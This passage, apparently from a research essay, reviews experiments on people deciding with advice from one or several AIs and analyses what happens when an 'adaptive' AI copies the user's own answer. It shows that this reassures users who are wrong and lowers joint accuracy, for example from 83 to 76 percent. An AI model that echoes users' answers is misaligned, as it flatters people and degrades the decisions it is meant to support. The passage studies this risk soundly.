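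Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment suggests how to study an adaptive AI among several advisers. They had 348 people each make 50 yes-or-no predictions about strangers' incomes, repeat offending or speed dates, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, but they erred on different ones. People decided better with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks, and five did no better than three. In the income task, participants whose first answer was correct kept it 60 percent of the time when two of three AIs disagreed with them, and 21 percent when all three did.

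If one of the three AIs copied the user's answer, some unanimous objections would become split ones. This would help people who were right at first keep their answer, but it would also reassure people who were wrong. The second effect could easily be larger, since the AIs were right more often than not. Only a small change to the experiment would be needed to test this.

Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure without advice. A person and an AI answer separately, their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. If people are right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time and all errors are independent, the procedure is right 83 percent of the time. If the AI sees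 the first person's answer and copies it half the time, the figure falls to 76 percent, because the second person is no longer consulted on many of the first person's mistakes.

When a question has no correct answer, such as how much to give to charity, researchers can still ask the AI for a recommendation with and without telling it the user's planned amount. They can then measure how much the recommendation made without that information influences the user's final decision. They can't measure accuracy or calibration, so they would learn how much adaptation changes such decisions but not whether it makes them worse.
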